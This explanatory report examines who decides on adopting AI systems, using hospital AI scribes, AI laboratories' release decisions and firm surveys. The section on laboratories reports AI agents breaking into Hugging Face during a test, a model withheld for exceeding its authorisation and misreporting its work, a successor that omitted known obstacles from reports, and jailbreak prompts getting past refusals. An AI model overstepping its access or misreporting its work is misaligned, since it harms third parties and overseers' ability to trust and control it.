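# Who decides on the adoption of AI systems, and do those decisions bind the future?

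## What is an adoption decision, and what could it bind?

The adoption of an AI system is the start of its regular use by a person or an organisation, whether or not anyone formally decided on it. Deployment and procurement are narrower terms. Deployment is putting a system into operation, whether by its developer or by an organisation that uses it. Procurement is the formal process by which an organisation buys a system and fixes the terms of its use. Adoption and procurement can each happen without the other. For example, doctors may never adopt a system that their hospital procured, or may adopt one that nobody procured.

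Economists, historians and philosophers have long disagreed about how far a society can reverse a decision to adopt a technology. Ten years later, it may find that it could still drop the technology, or that too much else has come to depend on it. The question is hard to answer for AI in general, because several parties each make part of the decision and because what becomes hard to change may be a company, a habit or a whole line of research. Hospitals are a convenient example. Many now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, and related assistants that draft replies to patients or summarise their records.

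### From the laboratory to the consulting room

The company that trains a language model, an AI that reads and writes text, is the first to decide who may use it and how. OpenAI announced in *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) that hospitals could link its chatbot to patient records in Epic, a widely used American record system. A hospital administrator has to switch the link on, and OpenAI does not offer it to individual accounts, so a doctor cannot adopt it alone.

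A regulator then allows the product, often by deciding that it falls outside the regulator's remit. Under *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), from Britain's medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, a scribe that only transcribes, summarises or drafts a letter for a clinician to check is not a medical device. It becomes one if the maker adds a feature that suggests diagnoses, or advertises that it guides diagnosis, even if the software is unchanged. Earlier guidance from NHS England, which runs the health service there, had suggested that using generative AI to summarise might make a scribe a device, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *AI-enabled ambient scribing in healthcare*. The boundary is less clear in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration has described some documentation software as administrative support but has not specified how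 far that description extends, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

When the regulator does less, the buyer has to do the checking. Under NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, each NHS body buys its own scribes. Suppliers on a national registry certify themselves, and NHS England checks that their entries are complete but doesn't endorse any supplier. Hospitals have many products to sort through. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint, counted 118 scribes on offer to UK clinicians in November 2025.

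*Environment Scan of Generative AI Infrastructure for Clinical and Translational Science* (2024) surveyed American research institutions, and 22 of the 36 respondents described a centralised decision. TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools* reports a national study in which 62.6% of US hospitals using Epic had adopted ambient AI tools by June 2025. Adoption was more likely at hospitals with high operating margins, and was 70.2% among nonprofit hospitals compared with 28.8% among for-profit ones.

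Most of the work comes after the purchase. Someone in the hospital has to connect the scribe to the patient record, set up templates, train staff and decide who checks the drafts. NHS England calls the connection to the record essential, partly because staff make mistakes when they copy notes by hand.

The doctor decides last and can ignore the system. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers pilots in which GPT-4 drafted replies to patients' messages. Clinicians used 12% of the drafts in one pilot and 20% in another; in a third, the rate rose from 17.5% to 35.8% at follow-up. Those pilots are now old. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a later study at a hospital outside the English-speaking world, clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases.

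Use of AI scribes varies in the same way. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a study of more than 1,800 scribe users at five US hospitals. Only 32% of them used the scribe in more than half of their visits. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found that 45 of 79 clinicians in a medical group that encouraged heavy use reached the threshold for it. The national figure of 62.6% counts hospitals, so it can include a hospital where many doctors still write most of their notes themselves.

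### Adoption without a decision

Much adoption is less orderly than this chain, because suppliers add AI to software that hospitals already run. Epic added AI Charting, a scribe, to its own record system, and seven organisations were using it at its release, according to TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (2026). At Providence, an American group of 51 hospitals, an Epic upgrade put AI drafts into 14 workflows. Staff accepted 84% of the drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Providence's AI tools hit 84% draft acceptance rate after Epic upgrade*, though this figure covers only the first week and comes from an executive's LinkedIn post.

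Both cases still involve some deliberate choice. Hospitals get AI Charting only if they sign on to it, and Providence has a policy of preferring AI tools inside Epic to separate ones. But a hospital that once compared products now accepts or declines an addition to a system it already has.

The MHRA describes a clearer case, in which a manufacturer can sell an AI scribe with no medical purpose and later add functions, so that a hospital that chose a transcriber ends up with software that proposes treatments. NHS England therefore wants buyers to have a process for reviewing such changes, which is sensible but depends on someone noticing them.

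Staff can also start using AI before their employer has decided to adopt it. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Adopt*, a guide to the use of AI at work, describes employees who use their own AI tools without any formal deployment, and NHS England warns of clinicians who do the same. *Adopt* also suggests that organisations could set an AI notetaker to start automatically with every internal meeting. One administrator would then make the entire staff regular users, though most of them had not chosen to be. The guide adds that defaults are powerful and need care.

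### Shallow and deep use

All of this counts as adoption, but some of it is plainly harder to undo than the rest. The Behavioural Insights Team places adoption on a continuum from shallow to deep. Shallow use is occasional and confined to a standalone tool, for simple, low-stakes tasks such as summarising a text. Deep use is frequent, touches core tasks such as decision-making, and runs through an organisation's processes. The team designed this scale to help employers get more out of AI, not to measure how hard a use is to undo, but it can serve as a first guess.

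A doctor who occasionally pastes a letter into a chatbot can stop without disrupting the clinic. Stopping would be harder for a clinic whose AI scribe fills in the medication list, proposes billing codes and drafts discharge letters, and which has shortened its appointments because notes take less time. That clinic would have to rebook patients and reassign work. Burges Salmon lists shorter appointments as a benefit, but the measured effects suggest that few clinics have gone this far. In the study that Mass General Brigham describes, users saved 16 minutes of documentation a day and saw one extra patient every two weeks.

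How often an AI system is used is, on its own, a poor guide to how much an organization depends on it. A doctor might use an AI scribe at every visit and still be able to replace it or switch it off, provided that nothing else in the clinic relies on its output. A system that runs once a month could be very hard to remove if payroll relies on it. Adoption surveys rarely distinguish frequency of use from dependence.

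### Supplier, reliance and direction

Deep use of an AI system does not by itself show what has become hard to change. It could be the choice of supplier. Some American hospitals report this supplier lock-in, meaning difficulty in replacing one company's AI system with another's. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems explore Epic's AI scribe*, some hospital IT leaders said that contracts with other vendors kept them from changing scribes. But Mount Nittany Health in Pennsylvania was planning to switch to Epic's scribe from Microsoft's, which cost a couple of hundred dollars a month per clinician. The only remaining obstacle was the price of Epic's scribe, which had not yet been announced.

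Mount Nittany's switch would not reduce its reliance on AI, meaning its dependence on *some* AI system for a task, whoever supplies it. Reliance can also grow where no AI company controls the user's access. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, reports on a European university hospital that runs the model Qwen3-235B on its own computers. The model has open weights, meaning its developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to copy and run. No AI company can withdraw the hospital's copy or raise its price. Over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with the assistant, and more than half of the clinicians used it at least weekly. This is evidence of habitual use, but it is harder to say whether the clinicians depend on the assistant, because nobody tested how they managed without it.

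Adoption might also bind which kinds of AI systems companies build and improve next. Corey Miller, a vice president of research and development at Epic, told TechTarget that the company had spent a lot of time on site with clinicians revising AI Charting and wants to turn the tool from a passive scribe into an active assistant during the visit. OpenAI reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 of its models' responses and that their feedback improves the models. One hospital system, UCSF (the University of California, San Francisco), went further and worked with OpenAI to develop a tool for searching patient records. Early adopters evidently influence what suppliers build, but this does not show that the influence is permanent or that a supplier could not change course.

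Evidence about any one of these is weak evidence about the others. A hospital might change supplier every two years and still never again write a discharge letter without AI. Easy switching could even deepen its reliance, because a buyer that knows it can leave a supplier has less reason to limit its use of AI. A hospital might also give up AI altogether without changing the direction of development, since thousands of other customers would carry on using it. And development might narrow while every customer remains free to switch suppliers. If all suppliers compete to draft notes faster, perhaps none of them will work on reducing the number of notes that doctors have to write.

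Three terms from economics help distinguish the claims. Path dependence means that earlier choices affect which later choices are attractive or possible. Lock-in is strong path dependence, in which leaving a choice costs more than any one adopter is willing to pay. The economist Brian Arthur published a formal model of it in 1989. A switching cost is what an adopter must spend or give up to change supplier or stop using a system. Mount Nittany faces switching costs and is apparently willing to pay them, so it is not locked in to Microsoft.

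### Collingridge's dilemma and technological momentum

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic explanation of why the timing of such choices matters. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge called this process entrenchment. Other technologies and practices adjust to the new one, so changing it means changing them too.

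AI scribes fit the part of the pattern that concerns knowledge well. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals on Epic had ambient tools by June 2025, but the five-hospital study, which tracked use for more than two years, appeared only in 2026. According to the national adoption study, most of the existing evidence concerned short-term effects on clinicians, and effects on patients still needed research. *AVT* (2026), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, reports that the health service's safety investigators in England had only just opened an inquiry into scribes in August 2026.

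The claim about cost applies less well here. Collingridge described inflexible technologies, such as nuclear power stations and the space shuttle, as having long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A scribe that a hospital rents by the month for each doctor has hardly any of these features, apart from its tie to the record system. By his criteria, one hospital should be able to correct a mistake fairly easily. The data centres that run the models fit his description of an inflexible technology better.

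Collingridge thought some control was still possible. Since nobody can foresee a technology's effects, he argued, decision-makers should prefer technologies that leave room for error. He defined the control cost of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision turns out to be wrong. Where nobody knows that cost in advance, he favoured options with low fixed costs. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options open. Genus and Stirling complain, with some justification, that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect this advice.

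*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that the dilemma also assumes a technology's effects normally become evident only as it spreads. A pilot is an attempt to learn about some of those effects before committing. NHS England allows pilots of AI scribes for up to four months. That is long enough to catch invented symptoms or trouble with regional accents, but much too short to learn how years of machine-drafted notes affect the way doctors think about their patients.

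Some critics, whose objections Genus and Stirling review, find the split between "early" and "late" too crude, because engineers and users keep reshaping a technology throughout its development. The history of the scribes supports these critics, because both the product and the rules around it were still changing in 2026, after hospitals had widely adopted it. Collingridge wanted the people whom a technology affects to take part in decisions about it, but Genus and Stirling complain that he never explained how to identify them or how they could prevail against more powerful interests.

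The American historian Thomas Hughes described a related process, technological momentum. He argued that society shapes a technology while it is new. As the technology grows into a large system of machines, organisations and trained people, it becomes harder to change and increasingly shapes society in turn. Hughes meant this as a middle position between the belief that societies freely choose their technologies and technological determinism, the view that human choices can do little to change the course of technology.

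Predicting effects early would ease Collingridge's dilemma, but even perfect foresight would not remove the difficulty Hughes describes, because a society may know what is wrong with a mature system and still struggle to change it. Momentum is also a property of large systems, and a hospital's AI scribe is not one. The record system underneath it comes closer. About 42% of the hospitals in the national adoption study use Epic, and other suppliers design their products to connect to it. An AI tool that comes as part of such a system may be hard to remove for reasons that have little to do with AI.

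## What do AI laboratories decide before anyone can adopt?

Hospitals and their software suppliers choose among AI models that laboratories have already agreed to release. These laboratories are companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A laboratory decides whether anyone outside may use a model, who gets it first, what users may do with it and when it stops working. It makes some of these decisions before the model has any customers, while others affect customers long after they have adopted it.

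### Internal use and testing

A laboratory's own staff are usually the first to adopt its models. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI used GPT-6.2 Astra internally before releasing it on 17 November 2026, under controls similar to those it applies to customers. The post discusses the model's system card, the safety report published with a release. The card describes the model as the first OpenAI has deployed *externally* that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, roughly the ability to speed up AI research. That wording leaves open whether OpenAI's staff had worked with such a model earlier.

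Internal use can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, including some for its upcoming model Astra, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It held back one large training run for later versions until 28 August while it set stricter security rules for the training environment.

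Before a release, OpenAI tests its models against its Preparedness Framework, a document that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

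On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. In later tests, Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer once the browser opened a file. On 1 September, OpenAI classed Astra as its first Critical model.

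Despite the label, OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough, and two days later it launched the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI must have stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, but OpenAI itself decides when they are strong enough.

It is less clear who within the company decides. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. *Path to Astra* refers to the decision-makers only as "we", so readers cannot tell what the group recommended or whether anyone objected.

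### A release that OpenAI called off

OpenAI sometimes holds a model back. In late September it dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had expected a major improvement in handling tasks without human assistance, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorisation and how it told users what it had done. These faults, which emerged in testing, matter most when a model works without human assistance.

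Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, she said the model had improved in some ways, such as avoiding tasks less often, but fell short of the company's standard for release. She is the most visible person involved in the decision, but she may not have made it.

Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model does what its developers and users intend), but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Poor reporting to users was one of the two faults for which OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 may still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1. Even so, the standard OpenAI used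 to withhold GPT-6.1 seems to have allowed some of the same fault in GPT-6.2.

### Who gets access first

Laboratories often use staged release, widening access to a model in steps so they can learn from each group of users before admitting the next. OpenAI gave most customers a version of GPT-6 Astra with tight limits on cybersecurity work. It gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems.

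The limits also affect other customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse, including work unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may then have to review the action before the task continues. If a company connects to the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API), the task stops.

OpenAI tried to measure how well the restrictions hold by using prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one in twelve got past Astra's own refusals, although OpenAI also runs other checks behind the model.

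Access to these capabilities has since been disputed. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* claims that with GPT-6.2, OpenAI began selling to the public what it had restricted to vetted security teams two weeks before. OpenAI says the public version has stricter limits and that cybersecurity functions require separate verification, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. The same article reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in all 12 attempts, at an average cost of about $168.

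The two accounts are compatible because the model on sale has the capability, but its safeguards keep most customers from using it. OpenAI admits that the safeguards may constrain some legitimate security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). It is less clear whether they would stop a determined attacker. OpenAI reports that it had to adjust the model's refusals after the model's resistance to attempts to get around them got worse during testing.

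Anthropic made the two levels explicit by releasing one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, each with a different level of safeguards. The pair was soon out of date, and by November OpenAI was comparing GPT-6.2 with Claude Fable 5.2.

Price is a simpler barrier, and the one most people meet. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that on the first day OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users of two of its work tools. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that a version for ordinary conversation followed a week later, again for paying customers, and that OpenAI gave no date for users of its free plan or its cheap Go plan. In October, by contrast, OpenAI had given GPT-6 to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users. Microsoft also offers GPT-6.2 Astra in its office software,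 so some employees could get the model through a product their employer already had.

### Terms of use and the Cursor dispute

Every customer accepts terms of use that limit what it may do with a model and its output, though large partners often negotiate their own terms. Laboratories can come into conflict over terms with governments, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, or with other companies, as happened over Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several laboratories.

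SpaceX, one of Elon Musk's companies, bought Cursor in mid-August 2026. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, proposed 12 November as the end date, and said Cursor would get no future ones. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI explained that it did not trust the new owner. After Musk acquired Twitter, the company had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, another of his companies, had violated OpenAI's terms. xAI did so by using the output of OpenAI's models to train its own, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of anything.

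The developers who used OpenAI's models in Cursor had no part in this decision, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) listed three alternatives. Developers could install OpenAI's extension in Cursor, switch to another laboratory's model, or connect their own paid OpenAI account, which would not cover autocomplete and several other features. A cutoff would have inconvenienced a small minority, since Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share at about 5%, which Engadget reports as a share of customers and Tom's Guide as a share of model traffic.

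The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new end date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the tool Grok Build. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the agreement adds GPT-6.2 Astra and strengthens the protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. The companies gave few details of those protections and did not disclose the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports unconfirmed guesses about OpenAI's motive, including that it wants more revenue before it sells shares to the public. OpenAI could have withdrawn its models, but it would have lost a popular outlet for them, which may be why it stayed.

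### Changes and retirement

A customer can keep the same model while the product around it changes. Less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to its system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Adopting an always-on agent is different from adopting a chatbot that waits for a question, even if the model is the same.

Google sometimes moves customers to a newer model automatically. It scheduled this switch for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to start on 1 December 2026. A customer that misses the notice adopts a new model without knowing it. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) warns that customers' software keeps working after the switch, but the answers, speed and cost change.

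At OpenAI, by contrast, a retired model stops working. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is due to leave the API on 11 December 2026, along with its smaller versions and the older model o3. OpenAI gave six months' notice. Versions that customers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on their own examples, stop working the same day, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). The replacement OpenAI recommends for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input text and 2.5 times as much for output text, though a cheaper model may be good enough.

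When a lab retires a model, changing the model's name in the code is nearly all the work for most software. But a hospital that had tested a letter-writing tool on GPT-5 mini would have to test it again with the replacement, by a date that OpenAI chose. Some people also become attached to a particular model, as the protests over OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o showed. Frequent retirements probably weaken supplier lock-in a little, though, because customers who have to replace their model every year or two learn to write software that makes it easy to switch models, including to a competitor's.

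### Weights that a laboratory cannot recall

A laboratory can do all this only while it controls the computers that run the model. Every request to a hosted model passes through machines that belong to the laboratory or its cloud partners, so the laboratory can refuse the request or end the service. A laboratory that releases a model with open weights gives up that control. It can take down its download page and sue someone who breaks the licence, but it cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded, or even find them all.

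Most of the safeguards also stay with the laboratory when it publishes a model's weights. OpenAI protects GPT-6.1 Astra by training it to refuse harmful requests, screening conversations with separate programs, and investigating suspicious use afterwards. Only the refusals are part of the weights, and anyone who holds the weights can remove them with further training. If OpenAI had published Astra's weights and then discovered the model's faults, it could have warned people but could not have withdrawn the model. Staged release therefore ends when the weights are published, because the laboratory can no longer narrow access if a later group of users has problems.

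The same fact protects adopters, such as the European hospital that runs Qwen on its own computers. TecAdmin recommends open models to readers who want to avoid forced changes. For example, OpenAI published the weights of its speech-to-text model Whisper in 2022 and will retire the hosted version, whisper-1, in February 2027. A clinic that sends its recordings to OpenAI will have to move to another model, while one that runs its own copy can keep using it for as long as it maintains the computers and accepts an ageing model.

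When a laboratory publishes a model's weights, adopters are freer to keep using the model they chose, but the release is harder for anyone else to undo. That difficulty hardly matters for a transcription model, though it would matter a great deal for a model that could find and exploit software flaws as well as GPT-6 Astra can.

### Do laboratories bind themselves?

OpenAI's delays in 2026 were probably expensive. It paused training, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its developer conference. Bloomberg reported that after a later pause, OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only once it had cut off their internet access. But these delays don't show that OpenAI was obliged to hold back, because it wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results, and it can rewrite the framework.

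Anthropic once made a firmer promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework, to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It weakened that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. There is a reasonable case for keeping such promises open to revision, since a company that pauses alone may give the lead to a less careful competitor. But competitors are most likely to be close behind when a pause would hurt the company most, so a pledge that the company can weaken because of competition may fail just when outsiders are relying on it.

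OpenAI's contract with Cursor was in one respect more binding than either safety policy. It gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after the change of owner, and SpaceX could have gone to court if OpenAI had ignored its terms. When a laboratory breaks a promise in its own safety policy, nobody can enforce that promise unless a government or an agreement with other laboratories gives them the power to do so.

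## Who decides inside firms, and how much choice do workers and users have?

About a quarter of American firms with employees now use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau surveys a sample of them every two weeks, and for the period ending 1 November 2026, 25.0% said they had used AI in the past two weeks, up from 17.3% a year earlier. The 25.0% figure comes from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Bureau's data by the consultant Kent Applied.

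Older figures are much lower, mainly because the U.S. Census Bureau used to ask a narrower question. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It then began asking about AI in any business function. Federal Reserve (2026) figures suggest that the share on the old question was around 9% in mid-2025, and the first result on the new question was nearly double that. Some of the increase was real growth. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the old measure grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, but growth at that pace would explain only about two points of the eight-point increase.

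The Bureau reworded the question again in October 2026 after an executive order, and now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI". The programmer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wondered whether the new wording would affect the answers. The effect seems to have been small, since the share went from 24.6% to 24.2% in the next survey.

Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones. By early October, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50, according to Willison's averages of six surveys. The share of workers employed at firms that use AI is therefore higher than the share of firms that use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms employed 32% of workers.

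Other estimates are much higher. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), but that figure seems to be based on customers of the corporate card issuer Ramp, who may not be typical. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). More than a third of the respondents worked for companies with over $1 billion in revenue, whereas most American firms are tiny.

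The McKinsey survey is more useful for tracking how far large companies have gone in adopting AI. Among respondents at companies above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents beyond trials, up from 27% in 2025. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22%. Only 37% of all respondents said AI had added to operating profit, about the same as a year before, so large companies have been extending their use of agents without much sign of a return.

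Firms seem to plan much of their AI adoption. TechInformed describes a working paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' expectations with later use. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. These are national figures, so they don't show that the firms that planned to adopt AI were the ones that did.

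### Eight decisions in a health system

Kim, Boag and colleagues (2023), in *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies*, give one of the most detailed accounts of how organisations decide whether to adopt AI. They interviewed 89 people, most of them at American health systems and their partners, between April 2022 and January 2023. ChatGPT was new at the time, so interviewees said little about chatbots and AI scribes. They talked more about models that predict, for instance, which patients are at highest risk.

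Kim and colleagues identified eight decisions a health system makes. It picks a problem, sets requirements for a product, defines success, redesigns the work around the product, tests it, rolls it out, monitors it, and eventually updates or removes it. Different people tend to dominate different decisions. In some organisations frontline staff raised the problem, while in others leaders picked it before any doctor or nurse had complained. Some organisations ranked problems centrally and others let each department choose. Departments with more money, such as radiology and cardiology, could get their problems solved before those in paediatrics or women's health.

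At the requirements stage, the organisation also chooses whether to build or buy an AI system. Buyers struggled to check the systems because vendors often lacked documentation or would not share it. Interviewees also said that the people who evaluated AI models were typically business administrators who didn't know enough about patient care. The staff who had to use a tool did not always benefit from it, which is a good reason to consult them early.

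Before clinical use, many health systems ran a "silent trial", in which the model makes predictions on live data but nobody acts on them. A health system could still drop the model at this point, and interviewees said that many did, because it was too expensive, did not work with other systems or failed in a pilot. Dropping a model is easier at this stage because no clinic has yet reorganised its work.

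The last decision, whether to update or remove a model, is the least developed. Many interviewees had never done either. They could list good reasons for removing a model, such as poor performance or a safety problem, but no one was clearly responsible for watching for them. Checks ranged from continuous monitoring to one review every three years. In one of the few removals they described, the software managed hospital capacity and had been built at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, but was no longer useful.

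Clinicians sometimes dropped a tool without any such decision. When a new tool arrived, they tended to stop using the old one, and managers found it hard to make them go back. A hospital can thus lose a tool through its staff's habits, just as it may acquire one. This probably happens only with tools that clinicians can ignore. Kim and colleagues also heard that a hospital often can't simply retrain an old model, because using it has already changed the care the model was meant to predict.

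### Chief executives and their boards

Consultancies that ask who leads on AI at large companies also sell advice on it, mostly to the same executives, so their figures deserve some caution. In its AI Radar survey, BCG (2026) found that 72% of 640 chief executives called themselves the main decision-maker on AI. BCG says in a newsletter that this is twice the previous year's share. The firm describes a shift of control from chief information officers, who run a company's technology, to chief executives.

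That is chief executives' own view, and BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026) gives it weaker support. The survey covers 351 chief executives and 274 board members at companies with at least $100 million in revenue. Asked who actually sets AI strategy, 47% of the chief executives and 39% of the board members named the chief executive, over alternatives that included the whole executive team, the board and a dedicated head of AI. Part of the gap between 72% and 47% may come from the wording, because a chief executive who approves what others propose could reasonably claim to be the main decision-maker.

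Boards also push firms to adopt AI. About 60% of the chief executives surveyed thought their board was rushing it. Board members who were less sure of their knowledge of AI were more likely to think the company was moving too slowly. Chief executives believed that 35% of their performance review depended on returns from AI, while board members put it at 27%. A chief executive who expects to be judged on AI has a personal reason to continue even if the early results are poor. In the AI Radar survey, 94% of organisations planned to keep investing even if AI didn't pay off in 2026.

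These surveys cover strategy and budgets. A chief executive can set both without knowing which AI tools departments have bought or which ones employees use on their own.

### Ways around the formal decision

Kim and colleagues heard that a clinical leader who already knew a vendor could start buying its software without a thorough central evaluation. Some health systems had set up organisation-wide committees to prevent this.

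Companies can also build software with AI coding tools instead of buying it. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could do this. Building may save money, but it also moves the decision from a purchasing department, which has forms and reviews, to whichever team writes the code.

Unapproved use by staff is harder to measure, partly because people have reason to keep quiet about it. Allen reports that about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work in November 2025, when about 18% of firms used AI. The gap does not measure secret use, because one figure counts people and the other counts firms, most of them small. Weighting firms by employment gives a fairer comparison, and that figure is still only 32%. Not everyone at a firm that uses AI will use it personally, so some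 people probably use AI for work at firms that report none. But the figures come from separate surveys with different questions, and the manager who fills in the Census form may not know that staff use a free chatbot, or may not think it counts.

Many firms also have no rule on AI use, so employees who use it without approval are not necessarily breaking one. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. Of those whose businesses used AI, about 74% had no formal policy on how employees may use it. These owners are probably keener on AI than most, so the average small business may have thought about it even less.

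Recruiters, like hospitals on Epic, get AI through software they already use. LinkedIn, where many recruiters find candidates, has built generative AI into its tools for finding and screening applicants. One recruiter told researchers that she probably used AI "more than I realize", because it was everywhere.

Firms sometimes buy an AI system for reasons that have little to do with the product. Banks that wanted work on SpaceX's share offering reportedly subscribed to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. The fees from a large share offering can be far larger than the price of software, so a bank might sensibly subscribe even if it thought another chatbot was better. Its staff may not adopt Grok, but if they do, they will be using a system that their employer chose for reasons unrelated to their work.

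### Professionals who can say no

Other professionals besides doctors can also ignore a tool that their employer has bought. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at the choice to use a tool separately from the employer's choice to buy it. They interviewed 16 people in the United States who worked in journalism, law, medicine, and public health or welfare, or who had studied such work closely.

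Four things influenced whether these professionals used a tool: their background, what they thought of the model, what might happen to them if it went wrong, and how it would affect others, such as patients or their employer. Interviewees in journalism, law and the public sector described using AI to search and sort large collections of documents. Doctors have a similar task in reading a patient's history, but the interviewees in medicine said that clinicians seldom used AI for it.

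Yu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how easily a user can catch a mistake. A public health worker who asks for a spreadsheet formula finds out at once if it doesn't work, but a doctor may not notice that a summary has left out an old diagnosis. Liability matters too. One interviewee in medicine said a clinician liable for the patient would not want to take instructions from an algorithm "unless they're going to take the liability away". Lawyers face similar risks and used the tools anyway, perhaps because searching documents by hand takes up so much of the time spent on a case and clients pay by the hour.

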